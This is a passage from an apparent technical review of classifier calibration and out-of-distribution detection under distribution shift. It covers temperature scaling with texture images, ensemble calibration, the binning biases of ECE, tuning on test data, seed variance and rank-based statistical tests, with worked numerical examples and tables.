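Roschewitz and colleagues trained each network with five losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, the last two combined, and focal loss. Focal loss multiplies −log p for the true class by (1 − p)^γ, so examples that the network gets right with high confidence count for less. They trained 240 models from scratch, using six architectures, and fine-tuned another 180 from pretrained models. They then compared ten post-hoc methods, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression and methods designed for shifted data.

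One of these, energy-based calibration, gives each image its own temperature. It computes the energy of the logits,

E(z) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

and fits one normal distribution to the energies of correctly classified images and another to those of misclassified images together with some semantic OOD images. An image whose energy is typical of the second group then gets a higher temperature. Earlier tests on corrupted images had shown excellent results for this method. But it had an advantage over its competitors, because it was the only one that used OOD images.

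To remove that advantage, Roschewitz and colleagues gave the other methods the same images, which are photographs of textures unrelated to any of the eight tasks. Each image's target label gives every class a probability of 1/C, where C is the number of classes. The researchers also ran the energy method without these images.

Calibration under shift was best with the texture images on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score and with every training loss. Plain temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as the energy method. The textures made a statistically significant difference, but the methods did not differ significantly once all of them used textures. The earlier success of energy-based calibration therefore seems to come mostly from its extra data.

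The two-class example shows how such images can help. Suppose we add ten textures for every 100 clean images, and the underconfident model also gives the textures a confidence of 0.80. The target for a texture is 0.50, so the average target falls from 0.88 to (100 · 0.88 + 10 · 0.50) / 110 = 0.845, and T rises from 0.70 to 0.82.

| Images used to fit T | T | Clean confidence | Clean gap | Shifted confidence | Shifted gap |
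|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean only | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.82 | +0.10 |
| Clean and textures | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.78 | +0.06 |

The textures lower confidence everywhere without giving T any information about the shift. This makes the model underconfident on clean data and less overconfident on shifted data. It would also explain why the textures need not resemble the task. Texture photographs helped with both everyday photographs and medical scans, although they are closer to everyday photographs.

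Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off between calibration on ID data and calibration on shifted data in Living17, Entity30, the tissue images, the chest X-rays and the retinal photographs. Methods that used textures sometimes had a much higher ID error. Following the advice could therefore worsen calibration for anyone who expects mostly ID data.

The best number of textures depended on the dataset. Setting it to about 10% of the size of the calibration set was a good compromise in most cases, and Roschewitz and colleagues used this ratio throughout. They chose it by comparing results on the same eight tasks, including the shifted data, so it may work less well on a new task.

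Density-aware calibration tries to correct confidence more selectively. It measures how far an image's features are from those of known images at several layers of the network, and raises the temperature when they are far away. This could lower confidence on shifted images alone. It helped considerably on the mammograms, had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays, and made calibration under shift worse on the tissue images when combined with two of the other methods. It can only work if shift changes the features, and Lehmann and colleagues found that this happens much less in some encoders than in others.

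The choice of training loss mattered mainly for networks without recalibration. Combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest raw ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. After recalibration, no loss was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy. Under shift, the raw probabilities from the combined loss were not significantly different from those of networks recalibrated with textures. Both approaches lower confidence, one during training and the other afterwards, so a user probably needs only one of them.

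The results for fine-tuned models were similar. Temperature scaling with textures gave the best calibration, averaged over in-distribution and shifted data, on six of the eight tasks.

### Calibrating an ensemble

The advice reverses for ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues drew random groups of three from the networks they had already trained and averaged the probabilities within each group. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members with every calibration method used. The best results came from applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging. Scaling the average instead gave better ID calibration on five tasks but consistently worse calibration under shift. Adding textures often raised the ensemble's ECE under shift, notably on the retinal, mammogram and tissue images, and harmed ID calibration even more.

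Roschewitz and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but averaging itself lowers confidence. The highest average probability can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the answer. If each member is calibrated, their mean confidence equals their mean accuracy, so

conf(ensemble) − acc(ensemble) ≤ mean acc(members) − acc(ensemble)

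An ensemble is usually more accurate than its average member, which makes the right side negative. Calibrated members therefore tend to form an underconfident ensemble.

This agrees with two 2021 papers that Roschewitz and colleagues cite as conflicting with ensembles' good reputation. Rahaman and Thiery found that deep ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members, and Wu and Gales gave theoretical reasons why calibrating the members is not enough to calibrate their average.

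Suppose three two-class networks give every answer a confidence of 0.80 and are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each is perfectly calibrated. All three agree on 52% of the images, and the ensemble's confidence on those is 0.80. On the other 48%, one network disagrees and the confidence drops to (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.60. The mean confidence is then 0.704, but the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, so the ensemble is underconfident by 0.192.

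If a shift lowers each member's accuracy to 0.65 but leaves its confidence at 0.80, every member is overconfident by 0.15. The ensemble's accuracy is then 0.718, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy depends on how the user calibrated it on clean data. In the second row of the table, textures lower each member's confidence from 0.80 to 0.75.

| Calibration | Clean confidence | Clean gap | Shifted confidence | Shifted gap |
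|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each member, then average | 0.704 | −0.192 | 0.664 | −0.055 |
| Each member with textures, then average | 0.670 | −0.226 | 0.636 | −0.082 |
| Average, then scale (T ≈ 0.31) | 0.891 | −0.005 | 0.850 | +0.132 |

Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling an ensemble's averaged prediction nearly removes the calibration gap on clean data but makes the ensemble very overconfident under shift. They also found that calibrating the members before averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident on clean data, and that the shift then offsets most of this underconfidence. In their results, averaging already lowers confidence enough, so using textures lowers it too far and widens the gap on both clean and shifted data.

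Independent errors exaggerate the effect, because real networks make many of the same mistakes. If an ensemble's members rarely disagreed, averaging them would hardly lower confidence, and the advice for single models should apply again. A much stronger shift could also make the textures useful. The rule against them is therefore supported only for the ensembles and shifts in this one study.

Lehmann and colleagues built each ensemble from five small classifiers that all used the same encoder's features, so the members were very similar. At the middle cloud severity, average ECE fell by about 0.04 for the satellite-trained encoders and by less than 0.01 for the others, though it rose for four individual encoders. Some of the improvement may not come from averaging, because they trained the ensemble members with a different optimiser from the single classifier.

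Ensembles of networks trained with label smoothing and entropy regularisation show the same trade-off. Without recalibration, they were better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks than ensembles trained with cross-entropy, but their in-distribution calibration was often worse. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models, with temperature scaling applied to each member, had the best overall calibration on both in-distribution and shifted data.

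### Training methods on corruptions and natural shifts

Temperature scaling can also cancel the benefit of a training method, as results in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* show. Yilin Zhang and colleagues compared training methods on corrupted images and three natural shifts from WILDS. The table gives ECE in percent, before and after temperature scaling. The networks are DenseNet-121s, except a ResNet-50 on iWildCam.

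| Training method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 23.5 → 17.2 | 41.2 → 13.3 | 12.2 → 6.2 | 15.0 → 3.6 | 41.9 → 5.7 |
| Label smoothing | 16.4 → 18.4 | 19.5 → 16.2 | 8.3 → 7.6 | 8.6 → 6.0 | 33.6 → 6.9 |
| Mixup | 14.8 → 17.8 | 12.4 → 16.3 | 2.6 → 2.1 | 3.5 → 3.9 | 25.2 → 5.5 |
| Focal loss | 13.6 → 15.0 | 13.7 → 10.0 | 6.3 → 3.7 | 7.8 → 7.7 | 28.7 → 4.1 |
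| AugMix | 11.0 → 8.5 | 16.1 → 7.8 | 17.0 → 8.2 | 22.2 → 3.4 | 48.7 → 3.1 |

On corrupted CIFAR-10, label smoothing, mixup and focal loss all had a lower ECE than cross-entropy before temperature scaling. Scaling raised the ECE of all three, and afterwards only focal loss still had a lower ECE than cross-entropy. These methods lower confidence during training, and a temperature fitted on clean images can undo that. On corrupted Tiny-ImageNet, scaling raised the ECE of focal loss from 15.4% to 47.6%.

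On the WILDS datasets, by contrast, scaling nearly always helped, often greatly, probably because Zhang and colleagues fitted T on data that had already shifted. WILDS provides validation images from camera traps outside the training set. In a further experiment on iWildCam, their networks were 60% to 64% accurate on validation images but 72% to 77% accurate on test images, which would be odd if the validation images came from the training cameras. If they did fit T on shifted data, the results suggest that labelled images from one new location can yield a T that works at others, and they do not contradict the failures of a T fitted on clean data.

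AugMix's results differed most between the two kinds of shift. Its raw ECE was less than half that of cross-entropy on both corrupted CIFAR datasets but higher on all three natural shifts. Its accuracy followed the same pattern, rising from 74% to 82% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and falling from 78% to 49% on iWildCam. A drop that large may be due more to unsuitable settings than to AugMix itself, since Wenzel and colleagues found that augmentation, including AugMix, generally raised accuracy under natural shift. Mixup improved raw calibration under both kinds of shift.

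Zhang and colleagues' own method, frequency-aware gradient rectification (FGR), assumes that networks become overconfident under shift because they rely on fine texture. It removes fine detail from some of the training images, much as heavy JPEG compression does. In one experiment, this filtering alone produced an ECE of 11.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, mainly through underconfidence. FGR therefore also computes g_cal, the gradient of a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered images. If the main gradient g would make this calibration error worse, FGR removes the part responsible:

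g_new = g − (g · g_cal / ‖g_cal‖²) · g_cal

To a first approximation, the step then no longer increases the ID calibration error. With this correction, ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 0.65%.

FGR had an ECE of 9.0% on corrupted CIFAR-10, the lowest in the comparison. That test set includes compression artefacts, so some of the gain may come from training on similar images. FGR also did well on the natural shifts, which avoid this problem, with an ECE of 2.4% on Camelyon17 against 12.2% for cross-entropy. Its lead over mixup's 2.6% is too small to mean much, because FGR's ECE on that dataset was 1.1% in another experiment in the same paper. On iWildCam, filtering without the gradient correction matched the full method's ECE of 2.6%.

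The effect of FGR also depends on the architecture. With a small Vision Transformer on Camelyon17, FGR lowered ECE under shift from 16.3% to 10.1%, but accuracy fell from 82% to 76%. With a small Swin Transformer, ECE fell from 16.0% to 8.2% and accuracy rose from 83% to 91%.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe that calibration is often best early in training and then worsens while accuracy improves only slightly. Their method saves the network at the epoch with the best validation ECE, then retrains from scratch with a penalty for moving away from the saved network's probabilities. A second penalty does the same for probabilities based on how close an image's early features are to each class's average. On ordinary images, this cut a ResNet-50's ECE from 3.4% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, with slightly higher accuracy. Using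 a later, more accurate checkpoint instead gave ECEs of 2.1% and 6.2%.

On the corrupted versions of both datasets, the method had a lower ECE than most competing methods at every severity. Xie and colleagues did not test image classifiers on natural shifts, and AugMix's results are a reason not to assume the improvement would carry over to those shifts.

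## How the evaluation protocol changes the ranking

Researchers who test the same trained networks on the same images can still rank the networks differently if they sort predictions into different numbers of bins, tune on different data, or combine results from several datasets in different ways. Some apparent differences between methods come from these choices.

### Two biases in ECE

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.70, the other half have 0.90, and the model is right 80% of the time on both halves. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although the confidence of every prediction is off by 0.10. This cancellation can only make ECE too low. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes it as opposite errors concealing each other within a bin.

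Narrow bins have the opposite problem because they contain few predictions. Even a perfectly calibrated model will have some gap between confidence and accuracy in a small bin by chance, and ECE counts the gap as an error whichever way it goes. Minderer and colleagues derive the size of this bias for the squared gap in a bin i with n_i predictions:

bias_i = (1/n_i) · (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 · Cov[C, A])

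Here C is the confidence, and A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the accuracy in the bin is α, Var[A] equals α(1 − α), which is largest at 50% accuracy and falls as accuracy rises above 50%. The covariance is positive when the model is more confident in its correct answers, which also lowers the bias. More accurate models usually have lower variance and higher covariance, so small bins bias the results most against less accurate models.

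This bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, on a test set of 10,000 images, model A is right 90% of the time in every bin and overconfident by 0.03, while model B is right 70% of the time and overconfident by 0.02. If all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, the bias in bin i is α(1 − α)/n_i, where α is the model's accuracy in that bin and n_i is the number of predictions in it.

| Bins | Model | True squared gap | Bias | Expected squared gap | Square root |
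|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | A | 0.0009 | 0.00009 | 0.00099 | 0.031 |
| 10 | B | 0.0004 | 0.00021 | 0.00061 | 0.025 |
| 100 | A | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.042 |
| 100 | B | 0.0004 | 0.0021 | 0.0025 | 0.050 |

Model B is better calibrated than model A, but it looks worse with 100 bins. The ranking also reverses under ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps. With 10 bins, the expected ECE is about 0.030 for A and 0.021 for B. With 100 bins, it is about 0.035 for A and 0.040 for B.

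Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins used to compute ECE can reverse the ranking of BiT networks on ImageNet. After temperature scaling, ECE had a nearly linear relation to the error rate, but the more accurate networks had higher ECE with few bins and lower ECE with many. Whether accuracy and calibration appeared to improve together therefore depended on the number of bins.

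The size of the test set matters for the same reason. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins throughout, which gives 400 images per bin on their ImageNet test set but only 100 on ImageNetV2. The smaller bins could cause part of any rise in ECE from ImageNet to ImageNetV2.

Several papers propose ways to choose the bins or avoid them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of a squared version of ECE becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of samples n, and cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to n^(1/3). *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, which chooses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* replaces the bins with a trained classifier, which for absolute errors only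 has to learn whether each probability is too high or too low.

More data does not make ECE less sensitive to binning if the confidences take only a few values. GPT-5.2 mostly states confidences such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small change in the bin boundaries moves many answers at once. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the model's ECE on the question set MMLU differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins.

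Minderer and colleagues recommend looking at accuracy and ECE together. The ranking of models by ECE changed with the binning, but the set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed.

### What the Brier score and NLL leave mixed together

The Brier score and NLL need no bins, so they avoid both biases, but they also reward accuracy.

Minderer and colleagues tried to remove this effect by fitting a line that predicts each model's score from its error rate and comparing what is left over:

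residual = score − (β₀ + β₁ · error rate)

A negative residual means that a model's probabilities are better than its accuracy would suggest. The differences between model families were largely the same as with ECE, which is good evidence that the main results do not depend on binning. However, a model can also have a low residual because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. Attributing the difference to calibration requires splitting the score into its parts, as Dimitriadis and colleagues do.

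### Tuning on the data used for the test

Many methods have settings that are easier to choose with examples of the shift or OOD data used in the test. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, choosing settings on the test domain turned a tie between IRM and ordinary training on Coloured MNIST into a lead of almost 12 points for IRM.

OOD detection has a less obvious version of the problem. Researchers often fit a detector on some images from an OOD dataset and test it on other images from the same dataset. This prevents the detector from memorising the test images, but it can still learn to recognise the dataset. For example, a detector that has learned to recognise house numbers will do well on new house numbers but may miss other kinds of OOD images.

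Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this matters on 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. They scored each detector twice on the same images, once after fitting it on other images from the same OOD dataset and once after fitting it only on different OOD datasets. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| What they fitted | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, other datasets | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
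|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear model on 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network on the same 13 scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear model on all the features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

The score in the first row combines the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes, and it has no constant to tune. The linear model on all the features seems to beat this score by almost 14 points on CIFAR-100, but does six points worse than it on an unfamiliar OOD dataset.

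Lee and Kang found that the loss depends mainly on whether the detector can identify which class an image is close to. They compared detectors that take the list of distances to each class as input with detectors that take the same distances sorted by size, which hides which class each distance belongs to. The unsorted list inflated the results more on every network. The number of parameters does not explain the loss. The neural network in the fourth row has about 140,000 parameters, far more than the linear model in the last row, but loses much less.

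Lee and Kang found no inflation on either benchmark when they followed the common practice of choosing one constant on a separate validation dataset, using the one OpenOOD provides for this purpose. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) similarly uses validation and test OOD images with no classes in common, and notes that earlier studies sometimes tuned on test samples.

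Other studies give every method its best setting. For each kind of artefact, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) chose the setting with the highest average result on that artefact over 25 seeds. This shows what each method could achieve, but a user who doesn't know which artefact to expect couldn't choose settings this way. The procedure also favours methods with more settings to try.

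The problem remains even when no real OOD data is used. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) discusses two substitutes, images of random noise and adversarially altered ID images. Both require choosing the strength of the noise or alteration, and earlier papers gave no method for choosing it.

### Random seeds and small differences in implementation

Retraining a network with a different random seed barely changes its accuracy, but it can completely change the ranking of OOD detectors. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 92.7%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The table shows some of the seven detectors tested, with house numbers (SVHN) or CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

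| Detector | Mean AUROC, SVHN | Highest minus lowest | Ranks, SVHN | Ranks, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 76.8 | 50.0 | 1 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3 | 23.0 | 4 to 7 | 4 to 6 |
| Energy of the logits | 84.3 | 4.8 | 2 to 6 | 1 |
| Largest logit | 84.4 | 4.8 | 1 to 5 | 2 |
| MSP | 85.8 | 3.3 | 1 to 3 | 3 |

On house numbers, nearest neighbour was the best detector with one seed and the worst with another. In the benchmark results that Szyc and colleagues collected, the best detector beat the runner-up by 0.1 to 2.5 points, so a single training run could easily reverse the order. But with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the three logit-based detectors took the same three places in all ten runs. Repeated training is therefore necessary to tell which rankings are stable.

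Detection results also depend on which version of an architecture is used. Three public versions of ResNet for CIFAR-10 had accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%, but when the largest logit was used to detect images of house numbers as out-of-distribution (OOD), the AUROC was 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1%. Changing the split between training and test images reordered the detectors. Choosing different OOD images from the same dataset mattered much less, changing AUROC by only about one point.

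Szyc and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors are unstable because they must estimate the variation in about 2,000 features from only 5,000 images per class. This explanation fits their image results but not their experiment on news articles. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT with eight seeds, MSP, which uses only the logits, varied most. Its AUROC ranged over 36 points, compared with 8 for the feature-based Mahalanobis detector.

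### Equal compute

Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at equal compute, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with several times the training compute. The result may depend on whether training or prediction compute is held equal. An ensemble of five networks takes more compute to train than Monte Carlo dropout, but dropout with 50 passes per prediction takes more to run. Dropout therefore uses less total compute for someone who trains often and makes few predictions, while the ensemble uses less for a service that answers millions of requests.

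### Known classes among the OOD images

An OOD dataset may contain objects from the training classes. If an image labelled as OOD shows a dog breed from the training set, a detector that correctly accepts it gets a worse score. Suppose a detector perfectly recognises unfamiliar classes, but 10% of the OOD images show known ones. It cannot tell these from ID images, so its AUROC is 0.90 · 1 + 0.10 · 0.5 = 0.95. A detector that only recognises the style of the OOD dataset could score 1 and rank higher.

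*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) notes that the creators of NINCO, an OOD dataset for ImageNet, inspected the images to remove objects from ImageNet classes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) marks overlapping data as excluded in its results for CLIP detectors on 17 domains. Neither paper reports how much this overlap changes the ranking of detectors.

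### Averages and numbers of wins

Most papers summarise results from several datasets in one number. The table shows invented AUROC values for two methods.

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Mean | Wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 91 | 88 | 93 | 86 | 57 | 83 | 4 |
| B | 89 | 86 | 91 | 84 | 80 | 86 | 1 |

Method A wins on four of the five datasets, but B has the better average because A almost fails on the fifth. A user whose data resemble the first four should choose A, and one who can't rule out data like the fifth would be safer with B. Neither the number of wins nor the average is enough to make this choice, so papers should also report the results for each dataset.

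### What rank tests can establish

Friedman's test checks whether differences in rank could be due to chance. It ranks k methods on each of N datasets, computes the average rank R_j of each method, and measures how far these averages are from being equal:

χ² = (12N / (k(k + 1))) · [Σ_j R_j² − k(k + 1)² / 4]

A large value is evidence that the methods are not all equally good, but not which ones differ. For that, researchers often use the Nemenyi test, which requires two average ranks to differ by at least

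CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where q depends on the number of methods and the significance level.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) compares four versions of a decision tree on 14 datasets in an example. Their average ranks were 3.14, 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96, and Friedman's test found a significant difference. But two versions had to differ by 1.25 in average rank to be significantly different under the Nemenyi test, and the best and worst differed by only 1.18, so the only valid conclusion was that some of the versions differ.

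With few datasets, these tests can detect only very large differences. For ten methods on five datasets, the Nemenyi test requires a difference of about 6.1 in average rank, when the largest possible is 9. *MARS* (2026) also warns that the test often misses real differences when there are few datasets. The simpler sign test has the same problem. If one method beats another on all five datasets, the exact two-sided test gives p = 2 · (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. (Demšar's table of critical values counts five wins out of five as significant, which is slightly too lenient.) A non-significant result on so few datasets is therefore very weak evidence that methods are equally good.

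Average ranks also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, construct a case in which two methods, A and B, each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so they are equal when compared alone. Adding three more methods makes their average ranks differ by 1.5, and B is then significantly better under the mean-ranks test. This happens because the added methods often rank between A and B on the datasets where B wins, but never on those where A wins.

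This also happens with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes on 54 datasets, each time alongside two of five other classifiers. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs. They recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the results of the two methods being compared and takes into account which differences are larger. It gave p = 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers were included. Average ranks ignore the size of differences, as *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* (2023) points out, so a method can rank first by winning on many datasets by tiny margins.

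Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report groups of OOD detectors that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one, instead of a single winner. They rank the detectors separately for each combination of ID dataset, OOD dataset, training method and measure, which gives the tests many more rankings. But Friedman's test assumes that these rankings are independent, and rankings based on different measures of the same network's outputs are not. The groups may therefore be smaller than the evidence justifies. The tests also can't show that a result will extend to kinds of data missing from the benchmark.

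### When annotators disagree

All the calibration measures so far assume that each example has one correct label, but many examples do not. If 60 of 100 people choose one answer, 30 choose another and 10 a third, a model that predicts 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 matches their judgements exactly. But benchmarks normally treat the majority answer as correct. The model then gets every such example right with a confidence of 0.60, so ECE counts it as underconfident by 0.40.

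Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, tested this on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for this task, with an oracle that always predicts the exact shares of the human votes. They also measured the distance between predicted probabilities f and human shares π directly:

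DistCE = ½ · Σ_c |f(c) − π(c)|

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Mean DistCE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The oracle is the worst calibrated of the three by ECE. Temperature scaling removes most of RoBERTa's ECE but brings its probabilities only slightly closer to the human shares. It also reduces the number of examples on which RoBERTa matches those shares almost exactly. The problem is probably smaller on most datasets, because ChaosNLI contains sentences chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them.

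The problem comes more from the majority vote than from ECE itself. If the correct label were one randomly chosen annotator's answer, the oracle in the example above would be right 60% of the time, so its confidence of 0.60 would be calibrated. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that a temperature fitted on one annotation per example worked as well as one fitted on the full distribution of votes. Their best method, which uses the full distribution, reduced calibration error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Two of their four datasets had real annotators, and they simulated the disagreement in the other two.

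Multiple annotations per example can also reveal errors that don't show up in an average. Hofman and colleagues tested four conformal methods that return a set of possible labels, which should include the correct one 90% of the time. On a synthetic dataset, all four reached about 90% on average. But the labels in the set had a combined probability of at least 90% for only 61% to 64% of inputs. Most datasets have too few annotations per example for this check.

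### Recommended practice

Gillis and Trappenberg advise comparing methods at equal compute and using several measures, because ID calibration is a poor guide to behaviour under shift. Szyc and colleagues had already called for repeated training runs, confidence intervals and full implementation details. If a detector is fitted on OOD data, Lee and Kang's results support testing it on a whole dataset that it has not seen.

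Hofman and colleagues recommend evaluating uncertainty separately for each use. Their results on active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people label next, show why. On tabular data, no uncertainty method beat a single network that chose the examples where its top two class probabilities were closest. On CIFAR-10, ensembles beat that network, but ensembles that chose examples at random already matched it. Most of the ensembles' advantage therefore came from being better classifiers. Without the random-selection baseline, it would have seemed to come from their uncertainty estimates.

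Nobody seems to have counted how many papers follow this advice, but the 2026 surveys and toolkits suggest that many do not. Hofman and colleagues report that researchers still test methods with the same purpose on different tasks, datasets and measures, often without documenting their settings. Gillis and Trappenberg rated 19 methods or groups of methods, but had to infer five of the ratings from how the methods work because the original papers had too few tests on OOD or shifted data. The computation required is one obstacle. In their active learning tests, Hofman and colleagues averaged ten runs on tabular data and five on CIFAR-10, but only three on ImageNet.

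## Whether accuracy, robustness or ID calibration predicts calibration under shift

People who choose a classifier before deployment often have only in-distribution (ID) data to test it on. Good calibration on ID data is weak evidence of good calibration under shift, especially when the candidates are versions of the same network. Calibration on corrupted images is a better predictor, and calibration on real data from another source is better still. Accuracy also helps predict calibration under shift in some comparisons. The main studies appear to disagree about how well ID calibration carries over, largely because they compared different kinds of models.

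### Three conflicting results

Ovadia and colleagues found that methods that improve calibration on in-distribution (ID) data do not necessarily improve it under shift. Minderer and colleagues found that the model families that were best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images were also best calibrated on a range of shifted versions. They concluded that designing models for good ID performance probably helps under shift too. Wenzel and colleagues found that calibration transferred from ID to shifted data worse than any other metric they measured.

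Ovadia and colleagues kept the architecture fixed on each dataset and varied the uncertainty method. Minderer and colleagues compared families that differed in architecture, pretraining and training recipe, and they point out this difference. An invented example shows how both results can be true. Each family has three models, listed in the same order in both columns, and ECE is in percent.

| Family | ECE on ID data | ECE under shift |
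|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 5, 6, 5 |
| B | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 10, 9, 10 |
| C | 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 | 14, 15, 14 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96 across all nine models but exactly zero within each family. ID calibration is therefore an excellent guide for choosing between families A and C, but it doesn't help in choosing among three versions of B.

Wenzel and colleagues mixed both kinds of comparison by pooling, for each pair of datasets, networks that differed in architecture and fine-tuning. They then averaged the correlations over all their tasks. An average can be low because the relation is weak on every task or because it changes direction between tasks. For example, a correlation of 0.8 on half the tasks and −0.6 on the other half averages 0.1.

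The ImageNet variants may also be unusually predictable. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on them was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy on ImageNet itself, while many of their other tasks showed no such relation. The result for model families may therefore depend partly on the use of ImageNet.

### How the starting gap can reverse a ranking

A ranking by ECE can also reverse when shift affects every model equally, as it did for the two invented models with signed gaps of −0.08 and +0.04 on clean data. Their order by ECE reverses once a shift raises both gaps by more than 0.02. A ranking by signed gap would stay the same, because the shift changes every gap by the same amount.

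Many calibration methods mainly change this starting gap, which may be why comparisons of methods on one network often fail to carry over. Removing the gap with temperature scaling before comparing models can reveal other differences between them. Several of the model families that Minderer and colleagues studied overlapped on a plot of ECE against error rate but separated clearly after scaling.

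Hekler and colleagues' results fit this account. On clean ImageNet images, ConvNeXt had a higher ECE than the older Vision Transformer before temperature scaling but a lower one afterwards. After scaling, the newer models also generally had lower ECE under severe shift, so ID ECE measured after scaling was a better predictor of calibration under shift than ID ECE measured before it.

### Calibration as a separate factor

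Wenzel and colleagues used factor analysis to see which of their metrics vary together. They built a table with one row per fine-tuned network and 16 columns. Six columns hold ID metrics: classification error, NLL, ECE, error under two strengths of adversarial attack, and a measure of how much predictions differ between groups of images. Four hold the non-adversarial metrics on corrupted images, and six hold averages over shifted datasets. Factor analysis approximates each column as a weighted sum of a few hidden variables:

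metric_i ≈ λ_i1 · f_1 + λ_i2 · f_2 + λ_i3 · f_3 + λ_i4 · f_4

The weights λ show how strongly each metric depends on each factor. Four factors were enough by a common rule of thumb, and each had a clear interpretation. The first covered classification error, NLL and adversarial error. The second appeared only in the metrics for shifted data. The third mostly covered ECE, and the fourth mostly covered the measure of differences between groups.

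A separate factor for ECE means that error rates leave much of the variation in calibration unexplained. It does not show that ID calibration predicts calibration under shift, because the table pools networks fine-tuned on 36 datasets. If some datasets give every network a high ECE, the ID and shifted columns will rise together even if ID ECE doesn't predict which networks have lower ECE under shift on a given dataset. Wenzel and colleagues avoid this problem in their main correlations by computing them separately for each pair of datasets.

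Those correlations show that ID calibration does not generally predict accuracy or NLL under shift. The average hides strong effects in opposite directions. Networks with better ID calibration tended to be more accurate at new camera traps in Terra Incognita but less accurate on the satellite images of FMoW. Choosing models by a rule learned on one dataset would therefore pick the worse models on the other.

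ECE on artificially corrupted images predicted ECE under shift significantly better than ECE on clean images did. For most other metrics, the corrupted images added little. One likely reason for the difference is that corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, as natural shifts usually do, and so reveals which models looked well calibrated on clean images only because of where their gap between confidence and accuracy started.

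ECE on other shifted datasets from the same group was the best predictor. That result comes from six of the ten dataset groups, because the four WILDS tasks had only one shifted test set each. The measure of differences between groups of ID images also predicted calibration, but not accuracy, under shift. An algorithm divides the ID images into groups on which the best classifier would differ as much as possible, so the measure needs no other data.

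### The same architecture on another dataset

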